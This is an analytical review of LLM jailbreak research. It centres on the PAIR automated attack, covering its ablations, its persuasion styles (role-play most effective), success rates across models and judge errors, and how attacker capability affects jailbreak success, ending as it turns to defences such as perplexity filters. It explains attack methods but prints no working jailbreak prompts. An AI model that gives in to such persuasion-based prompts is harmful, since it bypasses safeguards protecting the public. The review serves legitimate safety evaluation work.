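GPT-3.5 was the worst attacker, which surprised the team because it was the largest of the three models. They suspect that its safety training made it less likely to write attacks, and they could not write the beginning of its output as they did with the open models. An attacker model therefore has to be capable, write attacks when asked, and follow the format.

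The first and fourth rows should describe the same set-up, with Mixtral attacking Vicuna under the default instructions, but one gives 88% and the other 93%. The paper's main results also give 88%. The paper does not explain the difference. It may be chance, since the attacker model samples its prompts at random and a five-point difference is only five requests.

The gap between the 93% and 88% runs, whatever its cause, makes the smaller effects hard to trust. The run without the improvement note scored six points below the 93% run but only one point below the 88% run. The run without the example prompts scored 17 points below the first and 12 below the second, which is more likely to be a real effect. The team also noticed that without examples, the attacker model wrote more direct and less creative prompts.

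Chao and colleagues reported the opposite order in the 2023 version of the paper. When Vicuna attacked PaLM-2, an older Google model, on 50 AdvBench requests, the success rate was 72% with the default instructions, 70% without examples and 56% without the improvement note. The attacker, target, requests and judge had all changed by 2024, so how much each part matters may depend on the setting. The 16-point drop amounts to only eight requests, so chance may also have contributed.

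None of these ablations tests revision directly. Without the improvement note, the attacker model still receives the history and can change its prompt in response to a refusal. To measure the history's contribution, the team would have had to remove it and have the attacker model make 90 independent attempts.

### Persuasion styles

PAIR's attacker model works from one of three sets of instructions, each built around a style of persuasion:

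- In role-play, the prompt places the request inside an invented scene and gives the target a part in it.
- In logical appeal, the prompt offers reasons why answering would be sensible.
- In authority endorsement, the prompt presents the request as something that respected people or institutions support.

The main experiments spread these styles across separate streams, but Chao and colleagues also evaluated each style on its own. Role-play was the most effective on every target they tested. On Vicuna it found 82 of the 88 jailbreaks, so the streams using other styles added at most six. Authority endorsement was usually the least effective.

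Role-play jailbreaks were already well known, and PAIR's attacker model starts with instructions to use role-play and examples of how to do it. Much of the search therefore adapts a known technique to a new request instead of discovering a new one. This is still useful to an attacker, because a newly written scene will not match a filter or safety-training example aimed at DAN or AIM.

### The link to competing objectives

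In the conclusion of the 2023 version, Chao and colleagues connected their attack with Wei and colleagues' explanation. They believed that prompt-level attacks directly target the competing objectives of instruction following and safety, which makes them harder to prevent than token-level attacks. They did not test this, and the main text of the 2024 version no longer includes it.

The success of role-play is probably the best support for the remark, since Wei and colleagues attribute role-play jailbreaks mainly to competing objectives. PAIR also instructs its attacker model to aim for a reply that begins agreeably, which is also the aim of prefix injection. But mismatched generalization may instead explain some or all of role-play's success.

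Chao and colleagues also noted that PAIR's prompts often work on other models. In the 2023 experiments, 60% of the jailbreaks it found for GPT-4 also worked on Vicuna, although none worked on either Claude model. Shared objectives would explain this transfer, since developers train most chat models both to follow instructions and to refuse, but shared gaps in safety training would explain it equally well. The 2024 version of the paper attributes the transfer to similar vulnerabilities in models trained on similar data, which fits both explanations.

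The remark does not hold for all prompt-level attacks. A request translated into another language is readable, but Wei and colleagues count translation as a way to exploit mismatched generalization.

The measurements by Chua and colleagues are also evidence against the remark. Before the reply began, successful PAIR prompts produced a weak harm signal and an active refusal signal, nearly the reverse of what competing objectives would predict. The drift that Sabbaghi and colleagues observed might explain the weak harm signal. An attacker model that keeps rewording a request to avoid refusals may produce a version that looks harmless to the target, even when the answer still meets the judge's criteria.

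A researcher could run a more direct test, based on Wei and colleagues' controls, by taking role-play prompts that PAIR had found and changing only the instructions that push the character to comply. If the prompts stopped working, that would be evidence that they had worked through competing objectives. If they still worked, the unfamiliar setting would be the more likely cause.

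## PAIR's reported success rates and why they differ

PAIR found jailbreaks for 62% of requests on GPT-4 in October 2023 and for 48% in July 2024. Both figures come from the same paper, which Chao and colleagues revised with a new set of experiments. They changed the requests, the attacker model, the judge and the query limit, so the lower figure doesn't show that GPT-4 had become safer. Other researchers have since reported rates for PAIR from 0% to 98%, sometimes with very different figures for the same model.

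### The 2023 and 2024 results

| Target | Success rate, 2023 | Queries per success, 2023 | Success rate, 2024 | Queries per success, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 11.9 | 88% | 10.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10% | 33.8 | 4% | 56.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 15.6 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 16.6 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Claude Instant 1 | 6% | 28.0 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2 | 6% | 17.7 | 0% | – |
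| PaLM-2 | 72% | 14.6 | – | – |
| Gemini Pro | – | – | 73% | 23.5 |

The next table lists what changed. Llama Guard, the judge in 2024, is an open Meta model fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe.

| Condition | October 2023 | July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 50 from AdvBench | 100 in JBB-Behaviors |
| Attacker model | Vicuna-13B | Mixtral |
| Attacker's instructions | One set covering several kinds of persuasion | Three sets, each with its own style |
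| Judge | GPT-4, counting only a score of 10 out of 10 | Llama Guard |
| Query limit | 60 (20 streams of 3) | 90 (30 streams of 3) |
| OpenAI targets | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and GPT-4-0125-preview |
| Anthropic targets | Claude Instant 1 and Claude 2 | Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 2.1 |
| Google target | PaLM-2 | Gemini Pro |

The Vicuna and Llama-2 versions, the stream depth and the limit of 150 tokens per reply stayed the same. The rates of 72% and 73% for Google's models are for two different models, although they look like the most stable results. An appendix to the 2024 version reprints the 2023 rates but labels the PaLM-2 column as Gemini.

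The two sets of requests overlap only slightly. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, including 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, so in 2023 Chao and colleagues picked 50 varied requests from it. Only 18 of the 100 requests in JBB-Behaviors come from AdvBench, according to the *JailbreakBench* paper by Chao and colleagues.

Some of the differences could be due to chance. If PAIR's true success rate had been the same in both experiments, a gap as large as the one on GPT-4 would appear about 10% of the time. A fall as large as the one on Vicuna, from 50 out of 50 to 88 out of 100, would appear only about 1% of the time.

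The switch to Mixtral as the attacker should have helped PAIR, because Mixtral outperformed Vicuna in the 2024 ablations, and a higher query limit can only help. PAIR still did worse against Vicuna and Llama-2, even though these target models had not changed. The remaining explanations are the different requests, the different judge and possibly the new attacker instructions.

GCG's results suggest that the reported success rates differ because of the requests and the judge. GCG has no attacker model, and Chao and colleagues gave it about 256,000 queries per request in both years, yet its success rate fell from 98% to 56% on Vicuna and from 54% to 2% on Llama-2. On Llama-2, GCG also went from far ahead of PAIR in 2023 (54% against 10%) to slightly behind it in 2024 (2% against 4%).

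### How accurate the judges were

Chao and colleagues collected 100 pairs of prompts and replies, based on AdvBench requests, to choose a judge for the 2024 experiments. Three experts labelled each pair, with 95% agreement, and their majority vote was used as the correct label. About half of the replies were jailbreaks.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Failed replies accepted (false positives) | Jailbreaks missed (false negatives) |
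| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| Phrase-matching rule used with GCG | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Fine-tuned BERT (a small language model) | 66% | 4% | 74% |
| Llama-13B classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, but the team chose Llama Guard. They wanted to avoid counting harmless replies as jailbreaks, even if this lowered the success rate of every attack, and they wanted an open model so that others could reproduce the results. They describe Llama Guard's false positive rate as the lowest, but BERT's was lower and GPT-4 Turbo's was the same. BERT would have been a poor choice, however, because it missed three quarters of the jailbreaks.

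These error rates are rough because the test had only about 50 failed replies, so the difference between 16% and 7% is about five replies. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4 is much larger. Given the same instructions, one missed 7% of jailbreaks and the other missed 51%. A paper that names its judge only as "GPT-4" therefore omits the version, which can greatly change how many jailbreaks are counted.

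For an attack that submits one final prompt per request, the effect of these errors is easy to calculate. If t is the true success rate, f is the false positive rate and m is the false negative rate, then

$$\text{reported rate} = t(1-m) + (1-t)f$$

If GCG really did jailbreak Vicuna on every request, the success rate measured by Llama Guard would be 53%, close to the 56% in the 2024 results. So the change of judge could explain nearly all of the drop in GCG's success rate on Vicuna.

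The change of judge can't explain why GCG's reported success rate on Llama-2 fell from 54% to 2%. A rate of 54% with GPT-4 as the judge implies a true rate of about 49%, which Llama Guard would have measured as about 30%. The new requests were probably harder for GCG on Llama-2, unless the judges' error rates also vary a lot between targets.

In the later *JailbreakBench* paper, Chao and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 prompts and replies and chose a different judge, Llama-3-70B with custom instructions. PAIR's 2024 success rates are still based on Llama Guard's judgments.

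### Why false positives matter more in a search

If the judge misses a jailbreak, PAIR wastes one query and continues searching. PAIR stops and counts the request as jailbroken if the judge mistakes a failed reply for a jailbreak.

Let q be the chance that a query produces a real jailbreak. If the queries and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the search stops at any given query is

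$$p_{\text{stop}} = q(1-m) + (1-q)f$$

and the reported success rate after n queries is $1-(1-p_{\text{stop}})^n$. Of the jailbreaks that PAIR reports, a share of $q(1-m)/p_{\text{stop}}$ are real. The table uses a q of 1% and a limit of 90 queries.

| Judge | Reported success rate | Requests with a real jailbreak returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no errors | 60% | 60% |
| Misses 47% of jailbreaks | 38% | 38% |
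| Accepts 1% of failed replies | 84% | 42% |
| Makes both kinds of error | 75% | 26% |

The reported rate falls by 22 points if the judge misses almost half of all jailbreaks, and rises by 24 points if it accepts one failed reply in a hundred. These false positives also reduce the number of real jailbreaks, because PAIR sometimes stops at one before it finds a real jailbreak.

PAIR reported a 0% success rate on Claude 2.1, so Llama Guard must have classified none of the 9,000 replies (90 queries for each of 100 requests) as jailbreaks. Its false positive rate on those replies was therefore probably below about 0.03%, far lower than the 7% that Chao and colleagues measured for it. At 7%, PAIR would report a success rate of nearly 100% on any target, even one that never gave a harmful reply.

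Judges probably rarely misread a blunt refusal and make most of their mistakes on ambiguous replies, such as a vague answer or a story that touches on the request without giving real help. The 100 test replies probably included many of these. If so, false positives inflate PAIR's success rate most on models like Vicuna that often partly comply, and hardly at all on models that refuse flatly. This would exaggerate the differences between target models.

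The search may also make ambiguous replies more common. PAIR keeps trying until the judge accepts a reply, and its prompts tend to drift away from the original request. The reply that ends a search is therefore more likely to have been misjudged than a reply picked at random.

### Queries, cost and transfer compared with GCG

PAIR needs far fewer queries than GCG. The 2023 version of the paper reports an improvement of more than ten-thousand-fold, while the 2024 version reports more than 250-fold. The smaller figure seems to come from an appendix that lists GCG at 5,120 queries, which is 256,000 divided by the 50 requests. But GCG used about 256,000 queries for each request, so the larger figure is correct for successful searches.

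The "twenty queries" in the paper's title refers only to successful searches. On GPT-4 in 2024, PAIR's 48 successes averaged 23.7 queries, and each of the 52 failures used the full 90. PAIR therefore sent about 5,800 queries in total, or 121 per jailbreak. The same calculation gives 22 queries per jailbreak for Vicuna, 57 for Gemini Pro and about 2,200 for Llama-2. GCG needed far more, around 457,000 per jailbreak on Vicuna.

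| Average per request, Vicuna as target | PAIR | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running time | 34 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Memory | 366 MB (ordinary) | 72 GB (graphics processor) |
| Cost of paid queries | $0.026 | – |

The memory figures are not fully comparable. PAIR's 366 MB covers only the program that sends the queries, because the attacker and target models ran on other companies' computers. This is still an advantage for someone without a powerful graphics processor.

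Chao and colleagues also compared PAIR with ten popular jailbreak templates written by people, many of them versions of AIM or DAN. The templates succeeded 56% of the time on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5, 17% on Gemini Pro and 3% on GPT-4. PAIR did much better on all four, but it had the advantage of being able to try up to 90 prompts per request, while the templates' rates are averages over single templates. On Vicuna, an attacker who tried all ten templates might have come close to PAIR's 88%.

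In a separate test, the team took the prompts that had worked on one model and sent them to others.

| Source of the prompts | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude Instant 1.2 | Claude 2.1 | Gemini Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 71% | 2% | 65% | – | 2% | 0% | 44% |
| PAIR on Vicuna | – | 1% | 52% | 27% | 1% | 0% | 25% |
| GCG on Vicuna | – | 0% | 57% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

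PAIR's prompts transferred much better than GCG's to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but slightly worse to GPT-3.5. These rates cover only the requests for which the attack had already jailbroken the source model. Those requests are probably easier, so the rates would be lower over all 100 requests.

The GPT-3.5 results are hard to interpret because the model might have answered many of the requests without a jailbreak, as a version of it did in Luo and Han's later test. In 2023, only 12% of PAIR's prompts and 10% of GCG's transferred from Vicuna to GPT-3.5. Both rates later rose, to 52% and 57%, which suggests that the cause was the new version of GPT-3.5 or the new test conditions, not an improvement in either attack.

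### An independent test on ten models

Xu and colleagues ran PAIR with its original settings on 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o scored the replies, Llama Guard judged them again, and people settled any disagreements between the two. This should remove many false positives, though not those where both judges made the same mistake.

The team also wrote new requests with as little overlap with HarmBench as possible, because developers might have trained newer models on HarmBench itself.

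| Target | HarmBench | New requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.0% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 79.5% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.5% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.0% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 47.5% | 62% |
| Llama-3-8B | 37.0% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 16.5% | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.0% | 32% |

PAIR averaged a 50% success rate on HarmBench, sixth of 13 attacks. On the new requests, its success rate more than doubled on both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training on HarmBench could explain the increase for these two models, but the rate also rose by 14 to 24 points on four others, including two that the team classed as older, so the new requests were probably easier for PAIR in general. The HarmBench figures for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may therefore understate how often PAIR would succeed on other requests.

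A second table in the same paper gives different results for some of the same combinations of model and requests. PAIR's success rate against Mistral-7B on HarmBench is 79.5% in one table and 96% in the other, and its rate against Qwen2.5-7B on the new requests is 74% in one and 92% in the other.

PAIR does vary a lot from run to run. Xu and colleagues chose 12 questions, generated ten attack prompts for each and measured the standard deviation of the results. For an outcome that is either 1 or 0, this is

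$$\beta = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where p is the share of the ten attempts that worked. It is 0 if every attempt had the same result and 0.5 if half of them worked. PAIR averaged 0.31, the second-highest of the 13 attacks, and had mixed results on nine of the 12 questions. An attack on a single request can therefore easily succeed one day and fail the next.

But this randomness largely averages out over 200 requests. It would very rarely produce a gap as large as Mistral-7B's 16.5 points, so the two experiments probably differed in some other way.

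Xu and colleagues also measured transfer by testing prompts that PAIR had written for four models on three others. On average, 28% of the prompts worked. PAIR's average success rate on the four original models was 39% in the main test, so the ratio of the two averages is about 0.7. Xu and colleagues, however, report an average transfer ratio of 1.34. They divide the success rate on the new model by the rate on the original one, so a ratio above 1 means the prompts worked better on the new model. The average ratio is probably high because of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where PAIR's own rate was so low that even modest success elsewhere produces a large ratio.

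### PAIR on models from 2025 and 2026

*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) tested PAIR on more recent models as a baseline for its own attack. To save money, He and Li ran three streams of up to five attempts, or at most 15 queries. Mixtral was again the attacker. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, scored by two judges, and 80 from HarmBench, scored by HarmBench's own classifier.

| Target (up to 15 queries) | AdvBench, GPT-4 as judge | AdvBench, Llama Guard as judge | HarmBench |
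| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 6% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 2% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 18% | 80% |

PAIR's success rate depended heavily on the benchmark. On GPT-4o, with the same attacker model and query limit, it was 2% on AdvBench and 65% on HarmBench. The HarmBench results suggest that PAIR still succeeds on about a quarter to a third of requests against the first three models in the table, though the AdvBench results alone would suggest that it no longer works on leading commercial models.

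Part of the gap comes from requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which make up 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests. On GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, PAIR succeeded on 41% of the full 400 and 27% of the other 300. This implies a success rate of about 83% on the copyright requests:

$$\frac{0.41\times 400 - 0.27\times 300}{100} = 0.83$$

Many people would consider reproducing song lyrics much less serious than HarmBench's other requests, so the 27% is probably a better measure of how often PAIR gets dangerous help. That is still far above 0%, and the rest of the gap must come from other differences between the requests or from the judges. AdvBench has been public since July 2023, and developers may have trained their models to refuse its requests or similar ones.

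Fifteen queries is a small budget for PAIR, and He and Li's version made only three first attempts per request, compared with 30 in the 2024 experiments. He and Li therefore repeated some of the AdvBench tests with the full 30 streams of three queries each.

| Target | 15 queries | 90 queries | Average tokens per request at 90 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% | 0% | 347,844 |
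| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2% | 24% | 281,536 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 58% | 256,167 |

These rates are based on GPT-4's judgments. The larger budget made a big difference on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the 15-query results can seriously understate what PAIR can do. It made no difference on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although zero successes on 50 requests would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 42% to 58%. It would have risen to 96% if all requests had been equally difficult and all queries independent, which again suggests that some requests are much harder for PAIR than others.

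He and Li also had to raise PAIR's original limit on reply length. Chao and colleagues had cut off each reply after 150 tokens, but reasoning models can use up that allowance before they begin to answer, so He and Li allowed 1,024 tokens for the commercial models. Keeping the old limit could produce a low success rate just because the replies were incomplete.

To check their implementation, they repeated the 2023 experiment in which Vicuna attacked Vicuna on AdvBench, and got a success rate of 86%, compared with the original 100%. They consider this close enough, and it does show that their version of PAIR works. But if the two experiments had been the same, a gap of seven requests out of 50 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Using a different version of GPT-4 as the judge might explain the gap. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two papers is therefore weak evidence that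 one model is safer than another, even if both papers report the same settings.

Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable. He and Li later tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same 15-query version of PAIR. PAIR again failed on every AdvBench request. It succeeded on 3 of 80 HarmBench requests, compared with 24 of 80 on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts of two other attacks in this test before they reached the model, so filtering may also have lowered PAIR's success rate. PAIR might also succeed more often with 90 queries, as it did on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

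## Whether more capable models are harder to jailbreak

A more capable model may be better at recognizing what a user is really asking for, but it also has more abilities for an attacker to exploit. In 2023, Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not stop jailbreaks and could make new ones possible. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested hundreds of attacker-target pairs and found that more capable models are harder to jailbreak, but also better at jailbreaking others.

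### Why Wei and colleagues expected scale not to help

Wei and colleagues make a separate argument about each of their two failures. They think competing objectives arise from what training rewards, not from the size of the model or its dataset. If so, a larger model trained the same way will face the same conflict between refusing and following instructions. As evidence, they say the same principles for building attacks worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4, although some prompts needed changes. They suggest that developers may have to teach human values from pretraining onwards to remove the conflict completely.

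Wei and colleagues expected scale to make mismatched generalization worse, because a larger model picks up more abilities and safety training has to cover all of them. Base64 is again their main example. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear replies to 91% of encoded requests, while GPT-4 gave none. GPT-4 still gave unclear replies to 62% of requests in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They thought GPT-5 might be able to follow ROT13 requests, which would give attackers another method.

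The Base64 result shows that a new ability can create a new weakness, but it is weak evidence about scale in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 differed in more than size, and several attacks worked less well on GPT-4. One role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% with GPT-4. For both models, at least one attack worked on every request, so the combined success rate can't show which model was safer overall.

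### Testing many attackers against many targets

Panfilov and colleagues used 22 open models as attackers. They first removed the attackers' refusals, because safety training may make a model a worse attacker. The targets were the original versions of those 22 models, plus five closed models from Google and OpenAI, which gave more than 500 attacker-target pairs.

They ran PAIR with five streams of five attempts on 50 HarmBench requests. On some pairs they also ran Crescendo, an attack that works towards the request over several conversation turns, with a similar number of queries. An attack succeeded on a request if HarmBench's judge accepted any of the replies. For pairs tested with both attacks, they used the higher success rate.

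They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's 62%, and rapidly beyond that point.

Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, and less strongly with their scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion. This is plausible for PAIR, whose instructions name styles of persuasion. But models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, so a somewhat higher correlation among 22 attackers doesn't establish that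 persuasion is the cause.

### Predicting success from the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap between attacker and target as

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where a and t are the attacker's and the target's MMLU-Pro scores, written as fractions. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. An attacker that scores 62% has a gap of about +1 over a target that scores 38%. If the two models swap roles, the gap is about −1.

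For each target, they then fitted a straight line to the logit of the attack success rate:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b$$

The slope k shows how much a more capable attacker helps, and the intercept b sets the success rate when the two models are equally capable. The median line that they report has k = 1.5 and b = −0.7. At a gap of +1, it gives a logit of 0.8, which corresponds to a success rate of

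$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}} \approx 69\%$$

The table shows the same calculation for other gaps and for three individual targets, using the slopes and intercepts in the paper's appendix.

| Capability gap | Median line | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Vicuna-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 (attacker stronger) | 69% | 5% | 83% | over 99% |
| 0 (equal) | 33% | 2% | 54% | 95% |
| −2 (target much stronger) | 2% | 0.1% | 6% | 17% |

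For every target, attack success depends strongly on the capability gap between attacker and target, but it varies just as much from one target to another. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B have almost the same MMLU-Pro score, so any attacker has almost the same gap over both. Yet at a gap of +1, the fitted success rate is 5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 83% for Vicuna-7B.

Panfilov and colleagues exclude the three Llama-2 models and Llama-3-8B from the median line as outliers. They attribute these models' resistance to heavy safety training, which a general test like MMLU-Pro doesn't measure. *ACEA* (2026), a small test of attacks and defences, also found that the choice of target mattered most. With the same attacker and the same weak defence, attacks never succeeded against one target but succeeded in 21 of 30 rounds against another.

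The median line is also hard to reconcile with the individual fits. Only one of the 23 non-outlier targets has an intercept below −0.7, and their median is about 1.2. With that intercept, an equally capable attacker would succeed 77% of the time, not the 33% implied by the median line. The general pattern would be the same, but a target would need a much larger lead in capability to be equally safe. The percentages from the median line are therefore better used as illustrations than as forecasts for a particular model.

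Within a single target's results, the capability gap between attacker and target explained about 60% of the variation in success rates on average, but only about 30% for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every attacker in the study was weaker than these two models, so the data provide little evidence of how well they would resist an equally capable attacker.

### A better judge did not produce better attacks

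Earlier researchers often used an expensive model such as GPT-4 as the judge in attacks like PAIR. To test whether this helps, Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with different judges while keeping the attacker fixed as either Vicuna-7B or Llama-3-8B.

More capable judges led to higher success rates when only the judge's top-ranked prompt was submitted. When success on any of the 25 prompts counted, the choice of judge made almost no difference. More capable judges were therefore better at picking the best prompt, but they did not lead the attacker to write better ones.

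If the attacker learned much from the verdicts, more accurate verdicts should have led to better prompts, but they did not. This fits the view that PAIR succeeds largely through repeated sampling rather than revision. However, both attackers in this test were small, and a more capable one might make better use of feedback.

Despite this result, the judge's errors may still matter in the original PAIR, where a false positive ends the search. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring every prompt afterwards with a separate judge.

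### Does scale alone protect a model?

Wei and colleagues' claim was about scale alone, but companies usually change their safety training when they release a more capable model. If o3 is harder to jailbreak than Vicuna, the reason could be its safety training as much as its capability. Comparing models of different sizes within one family is a fairer test if, as Panfilov and colleagues assume, models of the same family and generation had similar safety training.

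The next table does this for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. It uses each target's fitted line to calculate the success rates of a weak attacker that scores 31% on MMLU-Pro and a strong one that scores 62%.

| Target | Target's MMLU-Pro score | Weak attacker | Strong attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16% | 90% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56% | 64% | 97% |
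| Qwen2.5-72B | 63% | 52% | 94% |

The more capable of these models were somewhat better at resisting the weak attacker but hardly any better at resisting the strong one. Among the Llama 3 models, size also gave no clear benefit against the strong attacker, whose calculated success rate was 76% on the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B, and 85% on Llama-3.1-70B.

This supports Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. A capable attacker could still get almost any Qwen model, and most Llama 3 models, to answer most requests. But their account doesn't explain why the weak attacker did worse on larger models. Perhaps more capable targets are better at detecting clumsy pretexts.

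One result from Panfilov and colleagues supports a larger role for capability. The curve they fitted to the Qwen2.5 models predicted success rates on the closed reasoning models fairly well, even though different companies had trained them. If safety training alone made those models hard to jailbreak, the Qwen curve should have overestimated the success rates. The match could be partly a coincidence, since the closed models were all more capable than every attacker, and any reasonable curve would predict fairly low success rates for such targets.

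*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth, 2025) studied scale together with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks. In all the models studied, attackers gained faster by spending more computing power than defenders did through adversarial training. The results also suggest that adversarially training larger models might give defenders the advantage in the long run. Like the comparison of Llama-2 with Vicuna, this suggests that capability is most useful to a defender who also trains specifically for safety. The paper also cites an earlier study that linked larger models with better resistance to human attackers, but that study covered only three model sizes.

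### Encoded requests need no clever attacker

The capability-gap study is much less informative about mismatched generalization. PAIR and Crescendo mostly produce readable prompts, and writing a persuasive one takes some skill. The attacker's MMLU-Pro score is irrelevant for attacks such as encoding a request in Base64, which a few lines of ordinary code can do.

Wei and colleagues' prediction that new abilities will bring new weaknesses could therefore hold even if persuasive attacks become harder. Their own example, Base64 encoding, has probably become less important. It helped attacks on GPT-4 in 2023, but *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a test of Llama Scout, an open Meta model, in which attacks succeeded 75% of the time with Base64 and 80% with no transformation. The model was very easy to jailbreak anyway, and prompts wrapped in role-play succeeded every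 time.

Developers can defend against an encoding once they have seen it used. It is harder to find all the unusual forms of input that a new model understands before attackers find them. Neither study measured whether the number of such forms is growing faster than developers can defend against them.

### When the attacker also improves

Panfilov and colleagues use their median line to forecast how successful human red-teamers will be, assigning them a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. Against a target that scores 95%, the gap is −0.77 and the predicted success rate is 14%. With an intercept of 1.2, which is typical of the individual fits, the predicted rate is about 51%. Both versions predict that people will find future models harder to jailbreak, but the predicted timing differs considerably.

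The forecast also treats a model's MMLU-Pro exam score as a measure of its skill at jailbreaking. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people can learn a trick on one request and reuse it on others, while PAIR and Crescendo do not. They also acknowledge that training a model specifically to attack others might make it much more effective without raising its MMLU-Pro score, although such attackers often transfer poorly to newer targets.

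Later work suggests that this second limit is important:

- *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that models trained to attack were more successful than Qwen3-8B without such training, even at goals unlike those they had trained on.
- *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that now includes newer work, reports that trained attackers with only one billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models.
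- In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), the smallest attacker, Phi-3.5-mini, succeeded 13.0% of the time against Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 7.3% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. The attackers were trying to get unfaithful answers, not harmful ones, so this is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

None of these is a direct test of the capability-gap curve. In February 2026, Panfilov and colleagues extended their study to more than 600 attacker-target pairs and again found that success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. They also retitled the paper *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, replacing "laws" with "trends", which is a better description given how much individual targets differ.

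A model can become easier to jailbreak when attackers switch to better models, even if the target itself does not change. Suppose a company's model scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, and the best available attacker model improves from 62% to 80%. On the median line, the predicted success rate rises from 11% to 33%. Models with downloadable weights make this more likely, because users can remove their refusals and no provider can withdraw the models. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that companies retest their existing systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

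If the best open attacker stays half a unit behind the newest target in capability, the predicted success rate stays at 19% even as both become more capable. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) found that reasoning models could plan and carry out jailbreaks against other models without further supervision, and usually succeeded.

This also changes how to interpret PAIR's low success rates on recent models. He and Li attacked models from 2025 and 2026 with Mixtral, which scores about 40% on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 85%, the median line predicts a success rate of about 2% for Mixtral and 33% for an attacker as capable as the target. When PAIR fails with an old attacker model, the failure may therefore reflect the attacker's weakness more than the target's safety.

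## Which defences answer which mechanism

Developers can defend a model by filtering or altering the prompt, by changing the model's training, or by adding a separate classifier that checks prompts and replies. A defence against attacks on competing objectives has to stop an instruction in the prompt from outweighing the model's training to refuse. A defence against PAIR has to make working prompts of any kind so rare that the search runs out of queries before finding one. Defences built for GCG do neither very well. Classifiers have some of the best published results, but the best-tested ones cover only a narrow range of topics.

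### Filtering or disturbing the prompt

A perplexity filter blocks text that is improbable according to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A text has a perplexity of 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20 given the ones before it. Ordinary English has a much lower perplexity than a string of unrelated tokens. Chao and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in JBB-Behaviors, so the filter let all of those requests through.

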